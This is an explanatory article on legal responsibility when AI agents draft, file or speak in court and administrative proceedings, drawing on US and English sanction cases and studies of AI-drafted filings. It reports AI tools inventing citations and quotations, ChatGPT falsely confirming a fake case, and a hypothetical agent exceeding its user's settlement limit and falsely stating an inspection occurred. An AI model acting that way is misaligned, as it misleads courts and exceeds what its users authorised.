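# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Files, Signs or Speaks for Someone in a Formal Proceeding

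## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for someone in a formal proceeding?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as filing a document, clicking a button or sending a message, as well as answering questions. People and businesses now use agents for some of their legal and administrative work, such as lawsuits, contracts, licence renewals and dealings with public offices. Much of that work has legal effect. A court paper can oblige the other side to reply, a click can form a contract, and a false answer on an official form can be a crime. When an agent takes a step that turns out to be false, unauthorised or harmful, someone has to decide which person is responsible, because a program cannot pay a fine or lose a licence.

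Most of the decided cases come from the United States. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of courts sanctioning people for errors in AI-generated material. He had counted more than 1,200 instances by April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

An act is formal if the law attaches consequences to it. An email telling a customer "we are looking into it" normally has no legal effect, but an email accepting the customer's offer can create a contract, even if the same program sent both. Lawyers use the word "attribution" for the rule by which the law counts an act of a person or a machine as someone's act. There is a separate dispute about whether the law does this by treating the software as a tool, as a legal agent (a person authorised to act for someone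 else, the principal) or as a person in its own right.

A person who asks a chatbot for a draft, then rewrites and files it, has used the chatbot as a writing aid. An AI agent acts for that person when it files the document itself. Many of the cases so far are harder to classify because the person filed a chatbot's draft without reading it.

Three kinds of formal act matter here. The first is filing papers in a case, such as a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a motion or a brief. The second is accepting an agreement, such as a settlement, a purchase or a website's terms. The third is making a statement that an office or counterparty relies on, such as an answer on a licence form. These kinds can overlap. For example, a person who cannot afford the fee for a federal lawsuit can ask the court to waive it by filing a declaration under penalty of perjury, which is both a court filing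 and a statement of fact.

Who performs an act can matter as much as its content. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief as valid because an unlicensed agent of the plaintiff had signed it.

### The people and the forms of responsibility

Responsibility can fall on five kinds of people or firms. The user is the person or firm for whom the AI agent acts. There may also be a lawyer who signs or supervises. The deployer is the business that uses the AI agent in its own operations or offers it to customers, and the developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The counterparty is the other side in the lawsuit or deal. It usually suffers the harm, but it may have to bear some of the loss if it knew of a mistake and kept quiet. One business can hold two of these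 roles, as when a firm runs an AI agent on its own paperwork and is both user and deployer.

"Answering for it" can take several forms. A court sanction is a penalty a judge imposes for misconduct in a case, from a warning or a fine to loss of the case. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs for filing AI-generated errors, an amount OPB reported as a possible record. Professional discipline comes from the body that licenses a profession and can end in the loss of the right to practise. It applies only to licence holders, so it does not cover litigants without a lawyer or software companies. A software company may, however, face a charge of unauthorised practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without the required licence.

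A firm can be bound by a contract without anyone having done anything wrong. The only issue is whether the acceptance counts as the firm's. Damages compensate for a loss and usually depend on fault or a broken promise. Almost any party can claim them from another. For example, a counterparty might sue a user, a user might sue a lawyer, and either a user or a counterparty might sue the developer. Criminal liability for a false statement normally depends on what the accused person knew, so it is the hardest of the five to apply when software wrote the statement and nobody read it.

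Each form of responsibility depends on different facts, so one act can make different people responsible in different ways. A lawsuit pending in Illinois is an example. As Kalish relates the allegations, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled out reopening the claim. She put the correspondence into ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and the chatbot agreed. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, all written by ChatGPT and containing one fabricated citation. Nippon Life is now suing ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, for interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and unauthorised practice of law. Dela Torre is not the defendant in this suit, although she filed the papers. OpenAI denies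 that ChatGPT has the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

### A repair firm and its AI agent

An invented example makes the forms easier to tell apart than a live case would. The owner of a small repair firm is being sued by a dissatisfied customer and has fallen behind on paperwork. The owner gives an AI agent access to the firm's email and online accounts and tells it to "sort out" both. US courts generally require a corporation to appear through a lawyer, but the firm is unincorporated, so the owner may appear alone as a self-represented, or pro se, litigant. Over the next week, the AI agent files a court paper that cites two cases that do not exist. It also accepts a settlement under which the firm pays the customer $9,000, although the owner had told it not to go above $6,000. Finally, it renews the firm's trade licence by stating on the form that a safety inspection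 took place, when none had.

| What the AI agent did | Who may have to answer | Forms of responsibility in play |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a court paper citing two invented cases | The owner; a lawyer, had one signed | Sanction; professional discipline for the lawyer |
| Accepted a settlement at $9,000 | The owner; perhaps the developer or a deployer that supplied the AI agent | Being bound by the contract; damages if the owner seeks the extra $3,000 from the supplier |
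| Stated that an inspection took place | The owner; perhaps the supplier | Criminal liability, depending on what the owner knew; damages if someone is hurt |

The licensing office could also withdraw the licence, whatever a prosecutor or an injured customer decides to do. The settlement is harder to resolve, because the customer did nothing wrong and could not see the $6,000 limit. The owner pays $3,000 more than they approved if the deal stands, and the customer loses a bargain made in good faith if it doesn't.

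The two invented cases are hallucinated citations, which are references to a case, quotation or rule that an AI system made up or misreported. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts these errors into cases that appear nowhere, references that lead to a different case from the one named, wrong page numbers, misquotations, and real cases cited for something they do not establish. Looking up a citation in a legal database exposes the first two kinds, which include the repair firm's errors. Someone has to read the opinion to catch the rest.

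### How many filings AI now writes

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used administrative records on more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, to measure how often people go to court without a lawyer. For about two decades, some 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023, and nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, the people who start lawsuits. When prisoners' cases and appeals are included, about a third of new federal filings are self-represented, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

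These records show who had a lawyer but contain no information about AI, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Their argument rests on the timing and pattern of the rise, which follows the spread of chatbots, appears in all but a handful of states, and is concentrated in simpler kinds of case, such as civil rights and foreclosure, where drafting the complaint is much of the work. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points instead to household debt and the retreat of federal enforcement agencies, and notes that simple cases are also the ones poorer people tend to have. That objection is fair, but *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which used about 2.8 million federal filings, found a similar surge and a fall in the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, from 42.3% to 35.9%, after ChatGPT's release. If hardship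 were the main driver, one would expect that share to rise.

Researchers looking for AI use in the documents themselves have to examine the text, and the resulting figures need more careful reading. Shah and Levy drew 200 random federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from the wording whether an AI model wrote a passage. They counted any complaint to which Pangram gave a probability above zero. That was one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% in 2024, more than 10% in 2025 and 18% in the first part of 2026.

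Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint, without a commercial detector, on how little its sentence length varies, how often it uses words typical of AI prose, and how varied its vocabulary is. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose combined score passed a threshold, then subtracted the share that passed it before ChatGPT existed. Among self-represented complaints in two large categories of case, the remaining share was 13.9% of freely drafted complaints, or 9.8% once complaints on standard court forms are included. Cohen-Sasson calls the measure a proxy for visible AI-like drafting, not a detector of actual AI use. Flagged complaints cited more law than unflagged ones, with a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words against 4.40, but among freely drafted cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged and 53.6% of the unflagged.

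Kalish attributes to both studies the claim that AI writing appears in over 18% of self-represented filings, and Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's sample as entirely self-represented. Neither study supports the claim. Shah and Levy's sample includes complaints by lawyers as well as by people without them, and their archive holds relatively few of the latter. Their 18% also covers only a few months of 2026, and their figure for the whole period from 2023 is 8.2%. Cohen-Sasson's 13.9% is an average from the end of 2022 through 2025. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, as seems likely, the share of their 2026 filings that contain AI writing is probably well above 18%, but that is an inference.

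State courts, which hear the great majority of US cases, show the same pattern. Hallucinated citations there are evidence of AI use that doesn't require a detector, because a judge has already found the error. One database held 1,353 such cases, 804 of them from self-represented litigants, when 404 Media consulted it for *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Researchers at Stanford calibrated AI detectors on documented cases of this kind, then estimated how many complaints resembled them more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from November 2026, reports that more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, did so, up from near zero in 2022. The count leaves out debt collection cases, and San Francisco's share is also above a third, according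 to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Among self-represented complaints in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, though those figures come only from a short news item, Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

The Stanford team also found that such estimates can depend heavily on a detector's settings. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints as its settings changed. Legal prose gives detectors fewer clues because it has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, and commercial detectors may never have been trained on it.

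Detectors sometimes flag human writing, and Georgetown Law cites research in which they did so more often for people writing in a second language. Shah and Levy found only one hit among 800 older complaints, which is fairly reassuring in general but less so for self-represented filers, because the archive includes few of their complaints. Missed AI text is the bigger problem. In one study that Georgetown Law cites, paraphrasing the text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in mathematical writing, reports that Pangram's version 4 caught only about 32% of AI-written proofs when it worked from text extracted from PDFs. Court filings are usually PDFs too, but complaints are mostly prose, which should survive extraction better than formulas.

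Even a correct flag from an AI detector doesn't show what the AI did. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a detector marked a Berkeley mathematics professor's newspaper article as partly AI-assisted, and that she replied she had used AI only to edit. A flagged complaint could be a litigant's own account with its grammar corrected, or a document that an AI agent wrote and filed while its user was asleep.

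## Why does the person who signs a court filing answer for what an AI wrote?

Court rules attach a promise to the signature on a filing, so a judge who finds an invented case does not have to work out how much of the document came from an AI system. In US federal trial courts, that promise comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. In December 2025, a California appeal court ordered a Los Angeles lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations. The judges reasoned that the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not that lawyer used AI, according to Bloomberg's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

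### What the signature promises

The current text of *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires at least one attorney of record, meaning a lawyer who has formally entered the case, to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The signer must also give an address, an email address and a telephone number. The court must strike an unsigned paper, removing it from the case, unless the lawyer or party promptly corrects the omission.

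A lawyer or self-represented party who presents a paper to the court certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that any denials of the other side's factual claims are warranted. A person can present a paper by signing, filing or submitting it, or by "later advocating" it, so a lawyer who relies on an earlier filing at a hearing certifies it again.

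The signer promises only that the paper is correct to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who gets a point wrong after researching it properly has not broken this promise, but citing a case without looking it up may break it, even if the lawyer sincerely believes the case is real. This standard is easy to apply to invented cases, because looking up a case takes minutes.

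An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the filer and wait 21 days before submitting it to the court. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper during this period, called the safe harbour, the opponent cannot submit the motion. A judge can also act without a motion by ordering the filer to "show cause", which means to explain why the conduct described in the order did not break the rule. The safe harbour does not apply to such an order. Either way, the penalty must be no greater than deterrence requires.

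An older version of the rule, quoted in a Supreme Court case on Justia, placed the sanction "upon the person who signed". The current version allows sanctions against any lawyer, law firm or party that broke the rule or is responsible for the breach. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, the court must also hold a law firm jointly responsible when its partner, associate or employee breaks the rule. An AI agent is none of these, so the firm is jointly responsible only if a human there broke the rule.

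### Why an AI agent cannot be the signer

An AI agent can type a name at the foot of a document and file it electronically with a court, but it cannot sign the document under Rule 11. The signer must be a lawyer in the case or the party, and the signature certifies what that person knows and believes.

If an AI agent types its user's name on a filing, the court could treat the signature as the user's. The user would then have made every promise in Rule 11 about a paper they may never have seen. The court could also treat the paper as unsigned and strike it unless the user promptly signs it, making the promises then. Rule 11 does not specify which reading is right, but the user is answerable for the paper under both.

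Some lawyers were careless about signing court papers long before AI agents could file them. Richmond (2025) argues in the *Drake Law Review* that lawyers too often sign by rote, when they should pause at least briefly to consider whether the contents are valid. When an AI agent fills in the signature block, the lawyer loses that chance to pause.

### Relying on a colleague: Mata v. Avianca

The first high-profile US case of invented citations involved a rote signature. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee. Steven Schwartz did the legal work but was not admitted to practise in the federal court that heard the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers. For a filing in March 2023, Schwartz relied on ChatGPT, which made up several cases. LoDuca testified that he had read the document for flow and large grammatical errors.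 He did not look up the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers and held their firm jointly liable. He wrote that good lawyers get help from junior colleagues, law students and databases, and that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the filing, broke Rule 11 because he had read none of the cases he cited and had taken no other step to check them.

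Relying on other people is sometimes a defence. The lawyers pointed to a 2015 case where a court declined to sanction a junior lawyer who had signed a complaint containing a false allegation, having relied on the client's signed verification, a partner's communications with the client and the firm's own files. Castel answered that the junior lawyer had no reason to suspect a falsehood, whereas LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited. By this reasoning, a lawyer who knows that AI tools sometimes invent cases can't use trust in the tool as an excuse, and by now any lawyer would find it hard to claim ignorance.

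Asking ChatGPT to check its own work didn't help Schwartz either. He produced screenshots in which he asked whether one of the cases was real and got the answer that it was. He then gave conflicting accounts of when he had asked, which counted against him.

### Carelessness and bad faith

At least in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, the degree of fault required for punishment under Rule 11 depends on whether the opponent or the judge raises the issue. When an opponent brings the motion, the filer has had 21 days to fix the paper, so the court can punish a filing that was objectively unreasonable. A judge who acts without a motion must find "subjective bad faith", which depends on the lawyer's actual state of mind. Castel acted without a motion in Mata, so carelessness would not have been enough.

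The judge found bad faith both in what the lawyers said and in what they avoided learning. He reasoned that an inadequate inquiry may be only careless, but that signing after no inquiry supports a finding of bad faith. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet. Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and in April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on holiday. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the made-up opinions attached. The lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May.

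The penalty was $5,000, and the lawyers also had to write to their client and to every real judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Judge Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or his orders.

### The appeal courts in 2026

Rule 11 governs the trial courts, so federal appeal courts have had to use other powers. On 18 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered the lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 over a reply brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, as Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod explained in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). Hersh's firm had filed the brief in an appeal against sanctions for bringing a lawsuit without investigating it properly, and the court had set those sanctions aside in January.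 Hersh was the only lawyer who had signed the brief, so the court questioned her about it.

Elrod relied on Rule 46(c), which allows appeal courts to discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and on the court's inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. She treated Hersh's failure to check the brief as unbecoming conduct without asking whether it amounted to bad faith. Carelessness can therefore be enough for a penalty on appeal. Rule 46(c) also has no 21-day safe harbour.

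Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility. Instead, she first wrote that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges could not find the quotations in the free databases she named, and her two remaining sources were generative AI products. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. They did not believe this, and thought it likely that she had used AI to write her first explanation too. Another judge had warned her eight months earlier, after finding that she had acted recklessly in a different case.

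In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026, the lawyer Steven Howe admitted using AI as soon as the court asked. He was representing John Farris at public expense in an appeal against a drug sentence. A member of his staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal research service Westlaw, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, and his office repeated the process for the reply brief. The judges became suspicious when they saw the first brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". That brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations appeared in none of them. It also misreported an earlier decision as reversing the kind of sentence increase Farris was challenging, when the court had upheld it.

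Howe explained that he was unfamiliar with the program. The judges replied that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can go wrong, even when a trusted legal company sells it. They also gave him no credit for citing cases that exist. Elrod had observed that hallucinations now often appear as false quotations from real cases.

The Sixth Circuit thanked Howe for his candour, but it removed him from the case, denied him any pay for the appeal and ordered the appointment of a new lawyer to write new briefs. It also sent its opinion to its chief judge, for possible discipline, and to the Kentucky bar. That looks harsher than Hersh's $2,500 penalty, but the two courts were dealing with different harms. The errors delayed the appeal of Howe's client, a criminal defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer. The cases support the claim that lying increases the penalty a lawyer would otherwise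 have received, but not that an honest lawyer always gets off more lightly than a dishonest one.

### Does the duty to supervise fit software?

The Sixth Circuit also criticised Howe for having staff supervise the AI-generated work instead of doing so himself or assigning another lawyer. It cited Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model code of conduct, which Kentucky has adopted in its own version. The rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their non-lawyer helpers act consistently with the lawyers' own professional duties. The staff member in Farris was a human helper, so the court did not have to decide whether the software also counted as a helper.

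I think the rule fits software only in part. A lawyer using an AI tool chooses the task, gives instructions and reviews the result, much as they would with a human assistant. But a human assistant can explain where a quotation came from and can lose their job for making one up. An AI tool can invent a quotation that reads exactly like a real one, and may well defend it when asked, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz.

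Whether Rule 5.3's duty to supervise nonlawyer assistance covers AI makes little practical difference for court filings, because the duties of competence and candour already oblige lawyers to verify their citations, whatever tools they use. Rule 5.3 would matter more when there is no single paper to check, for example if a firm let an AI agent correspond with opponents for months. A disciplinary body could then ask what limits the lawyer had set and how often anyone had looked at the messages.

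Software may eventually do part of the checking. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and a program that looks up every citation in a database of judgments could be a reasonable way to confirm that the cases exist, though not that they support the argument. For now, the Sixth Circuit expects lawyers who use AI to check every citation for accuracy themselves.

### The English position

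English courts reach much the same result through lawyers' professional duties. In the Ayinde case, a homeless applicant challenged a London council's failure to give him interim accommodation. His barrister, Sarah Forey, signed a document that cited five cases that did not exist. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports that Mr Justice Ritchie harshly criticised the applicant's solicitors for calling these "cosmetic errors". Ritchie could not determine whether AI had caused them, but he still ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs (the expense that lawyers' misconduct causes another party) and referred them to their regulators.

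The case then went to a higher-level court of two judges, along with another case involving false citations. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), giving the court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments. The duty also applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Sharp also called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures against misuse, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so. Rule 11 makes a firm share responsibility for a violation, but does not make that depend on what the firm's leaders did to prevent it.

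English law also distinguishes carelessness from dishonesty. Negligence can justify a wasted costs order. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. In the worst cases, deliberately putting false material before a court is perverting the course of justice, a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Sharp listed an immediate, full and truthful explanation among the factors that affect the court's response, and said a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough.

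### Signing or declaring

US courts disagree on whether a separate declaration about AI adds anything if the signer already answers for everything in a paper. The federal trial court for northern Texas requires lawyers who used generative AI to prepare a brief to say so on the first page, and one Pennsylvania judge also wants to know which tool a lawyer used and which passages it wrote. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from northern Texas, considered making lawyers and self-represented litigants certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy. A lawyer in Dallas may therefore have to disclose AI use in the trial court but not on appeal.

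In England, the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, opposed a general requirement for lawyers to declare AI use. Its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposed that a claim or defence needed no new rule if it bore the name of the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. The council expected AI to become hard to separate from ordinary legal software and feared that declarations would lead to more questions and delay. It also described Garfield Law, a firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents. The regulator let the firm operate on condition that designated solicitors remained accountable. The council's final report in October 2026 kept this position, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

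The council took a stricter view of evidence. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports its view that witnesses of fact should have to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, so that the evidence is in their own words. Expert witnesses should disclose enough about their use of AI for the other side to test their conclusions. In November a UK judge instructed experts to be transparent in this way (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The distinction between lawyers and witnesses seems right to me, because a lawyer can check and adopt an argument that someone else wrote, while a witness is vouching for what they saw or remember.

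### Speaking through an avatar

A party can also use AI to speak in court. In Dewald v. MassMutual Metro, in March 2025, a New York appeals court allowed a self-represented appellant to submit a recorded oral argument. The video showed an avatar, an artificial person generated with AI, reading a script. *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) recounts that the appellant had not told the court about the avatar beforehand, and that the judges were surprised when the appellant admitted using it. AI may have written the script too.

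The problem in Dewald was that the appellant did not tell the court that an avatar would deliver the argument, not that the argument cited an invented case. The court had given the appellant permission to present an argument, and the argument was the appellant's no matter who or what delivered it. In a federal trial court, Rule 11 would cover a speech like this if it repeated a contention from a written filing, because that is "later advocating" the paper. If the avatar made a claim that was in no filing, the judge would have to use other powers, such as the inherent power to punish abuse of the process. A litigant can check a recorded script before the hearing, but nobody could check an AI agent's live answers to the judges' questions before the court heard them.

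### The repair firm's court paper

The owner of the repair firm in the earlier example is self-represented, and the AI agent filed a paper citing two invented cases. A customer's lawsuit would probably be in a state court, but state rules can be close to the federal one. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 11. Signing of Pleadings, Motions, and Other Documents*, for example, also requires a self-represented party to sign every document. The AI agent can't be the signer, so the owner answers for the paper. If the owner had hired a lawyer who signed it, the lawyer would answer for the two cases, as would the lawyer's firm under the federal rule.

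Telling the AI agent to "sort out" the paperwork doesn't count as an inquiry. A judge would probably expect less legal research from a repairer than from a lawyer, but searching for two case names on a free website takes no legal training. The owner's strongest argument is that they didn't know the cases were fake, which may rule out bad faith but doesn't show that they took reasonable care.

Under the federal rule, the owner could avoid sanctions on the customer's motion by withdrawing the paper within 21 days. But the AI agent also manages the owner's email, so it might overlook the motion or answer it by insisting that the cases are real. It might also reply to a judge's order to show cause with an invented account of where the cases came from, leaving the owner with two false papers to explain. The owner should read the motion personally, withdraw the paper and tell the court that an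 AI agent wrote and filed it.

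## How do courts divide the penalty among lawyers, firms, clients and people without lawyers?

The repair firm's owner appears alone, so only the owner can be penalized for the two invented cases. When lawyers are involved, a penalty could usually fall on several people. One lawyer may have used the AI tool and another signed the paper, while the client may never have seen it. Judges have wide discretion over how to divide a penalty, and their orders from 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in the amounts and in who pays.

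### Splitting it within a legal team

Lexos Media, a patent owner, sued the online retailer Overstock in a Kansas federal court. Five lawyers signed Lexos's briefs opposing two of Overstock's motions, and the briefs contained cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), one of the five, Sandeep Seth, had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. He told the court that he had meant to check them but had not, while his mother and aunt were in hospital shortly before their deaths.

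Judge Julie Robinson held in February 2026 that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11, even though four of them did not know that Seth had used ChatGPT, as Thyagarajan (2026) reports in *US court sanctions lawyers for filing AI-generated fake case laws*. She reasoned that every signer has a duty to inquire into the law and cannot delegate that duty to a colleague.

Robinson then set the fines according to what each lawyer had done. Seth owed $5,000, lost his permission to appear in that court and had to report himself to his licensing authorities. Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula, who had signed without reading the briefs, owed $3,000 each. David Cooper, the team's Kansas lawyer, owed $1,000. He had read the briefs but not checked the citations, even though he had found a citation error in an earlier brief. Michael Doell, the fifth signer, owed nothing. His superiors had told him to draft much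 of one brief and to make only limited edits to Seth's work. Robinson thought a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors, but that Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

On this scale, signing without reading draws a heavier penalty than reading without checking. If an AI agent drafted and filed papers for a firm, every lawyer named on them could easily end up in the same position as Joe and Kula. Their firm said it did not allow AI in drafting briefs, but the ban did not protect against AI use by a co-counsel at another firm.

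Courts elsewhere have also tended to impose the largest penalties on the lawyer who produced the errors. The amounts for Wadsworth and Couvrette in the table come from *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), which gives the legal data company Vaquill's reading of the orders. The Pennsylvania amount comes from Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), and the Delaware amounts come from Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

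| Case | Lawyers who paid most | Other lawyers on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Wadsworth v. Walmart (Wyoming, February 2025) | $3,000 for the drafter, who also lost permission to appear in the case | $1,000 each for two signers |
| IBSpot.com's case (Pennsylvania, January 2026) | $4,000 to a non-profit legal service | Local counsel had to share his firm's AI policy with a lawyers' group |
| Lexos v. Overstock (Kansas, February 2026) | $5,000 | $3,000, $3,000, $1,000 and nothing |
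| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026) | $95,998.72 | $14,205.66 for local counsel |
| Federal court in Delaware (November 2026) | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | Nothing for local counsel |

Judges disagree most about how to penalize local counsel. A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court for a single case (admission pro hac vice), but only alongside local counsel, a lawyer who belongs to that court's bar. In the Pennsylvania case, the client spent almost a month looking for local counsel (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2026). The lawyer it eventually found signed a brief and filed it with his own electronic filing credentials, but he did not have to pay anything.

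Timothy Murphy, the local counsel in Couvrette, paid more than $14,000 although he had signed none of the offending briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), a law blog post, reproduces Judge Mark Clarke's reasons. The Oregon court's local rules require local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in the case. Murphy argued that the phrase was vague and that nobody had told him to act as a check on the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi. Clarke answered that he had warned the parties about breaches of the local rules after an earlier error by Brigandi, and had advised Murphy to help prevent more. Murphy also had "serious concerns" about working with Brigandi, but decided not to withdraw until the briefs were in. Clarke called his inaction a wilful violation.

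Clarke also wrote that meaningful participation does not ordinarily require local counsel to check the other lawyer's citations. He therefore penalised Murphy for his absence from the case, but set the penalty at 15% of the legal fees that the bad briefs had caused. Nobody can know whether Murphy would have caught the errors if he had taken part.

The Delaware local counsel told the court that he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and the other two had all broken professional rules, but sanctioned only the other two. Accepting responsibility probably helped him, but it can't be the whole explanation. Seth also accepted responsibility, yet he paid the largest fine in Lexos because he was the source of the errors.

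### When the firm pays

Courts differ on how far to apply Rule 11's default that a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. In Lacey v. State Farm, a May 2025 California case, a special master (someone the court appoints to handle part of a case) ordered two firms to pay a total of $31,100 and sanctioned no individual lawyer, according to Vaquill.

The Delaware Court of Chancery divided responsibility in the opposite way in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), where the judge described a brief with fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the judge fined one lawyer for failing to verify the brief and decided not to penalise the firm.

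Fining the firm makes more sense when the firm's practices are at fault, for example when nobody is assigned to check citations. In Lexos, Robinson tried to address that kind of fault by ordering Joe to file a certificate describing his firm's procedures for ensuring accurate filings. Such an order would suit a firm that runs an AI agent across many cases better than a firm with one careless lawyer, because a fault in the agent's set-up could recur in every case.

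Some judges now also criticise opposing lawyers who fail to catch fake citations. According to the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court in Nuvola v. Wright called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which turned out to be fake. The court expected each side to do at least a basic check, but it did not sanction him because he had cited no fake cases himself.

### How courts set the amount

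Oregon has come closest to a fixed schedule of penalties. In December 2025 its Court of Appeals decided in Ringo to charge $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Clarke applied those amounts in Couvrette, where Joanne Couvrette had sued two of her brothers over a winery. Brigandi, whose son was dating her daughter, represented her side for free. Her side's three briefs cited 15 invented cases, for a penalty of $7,500, and contained eight fabricated quotations attributed to real sources, for another $8,000.

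The opponents' legal fees added $94,704.38, of which Brigandi owed 85%. The fine and fees come to $110,204.38, slightly more than the $109,700 in press reports. Clarke explained why he did not stop at the set fines for fake cases: "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." A lawyer who knew the fine for a fake case might decide that the time saved on research was worth it.

Courts also reduce their set fines when the facts are sympathetic. In March 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals could have fined William Ghiorso $16,500 for 15 invented cases and nine fabricated quotations, but it limited the fine to $10,000. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the presiding judge said Ghiorso had had serious health problems for some time. Vaquill adds that he gave the court a detailed explanation and introduced new office procedures.

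What lawyers do after someone spots the fakes can matter more than the number of fakes. Brigandi filed amended briefs that no longer cited the invented cases but kept most of the legal claims those cases had supported. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. By contrast, *Parade of Horribles*, an article on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, describes a firm that had cited two invented cases in the same Oregon federal court. The firm promptly admitted the mistake and took its own steps to correct it, and the judge was satisfied.

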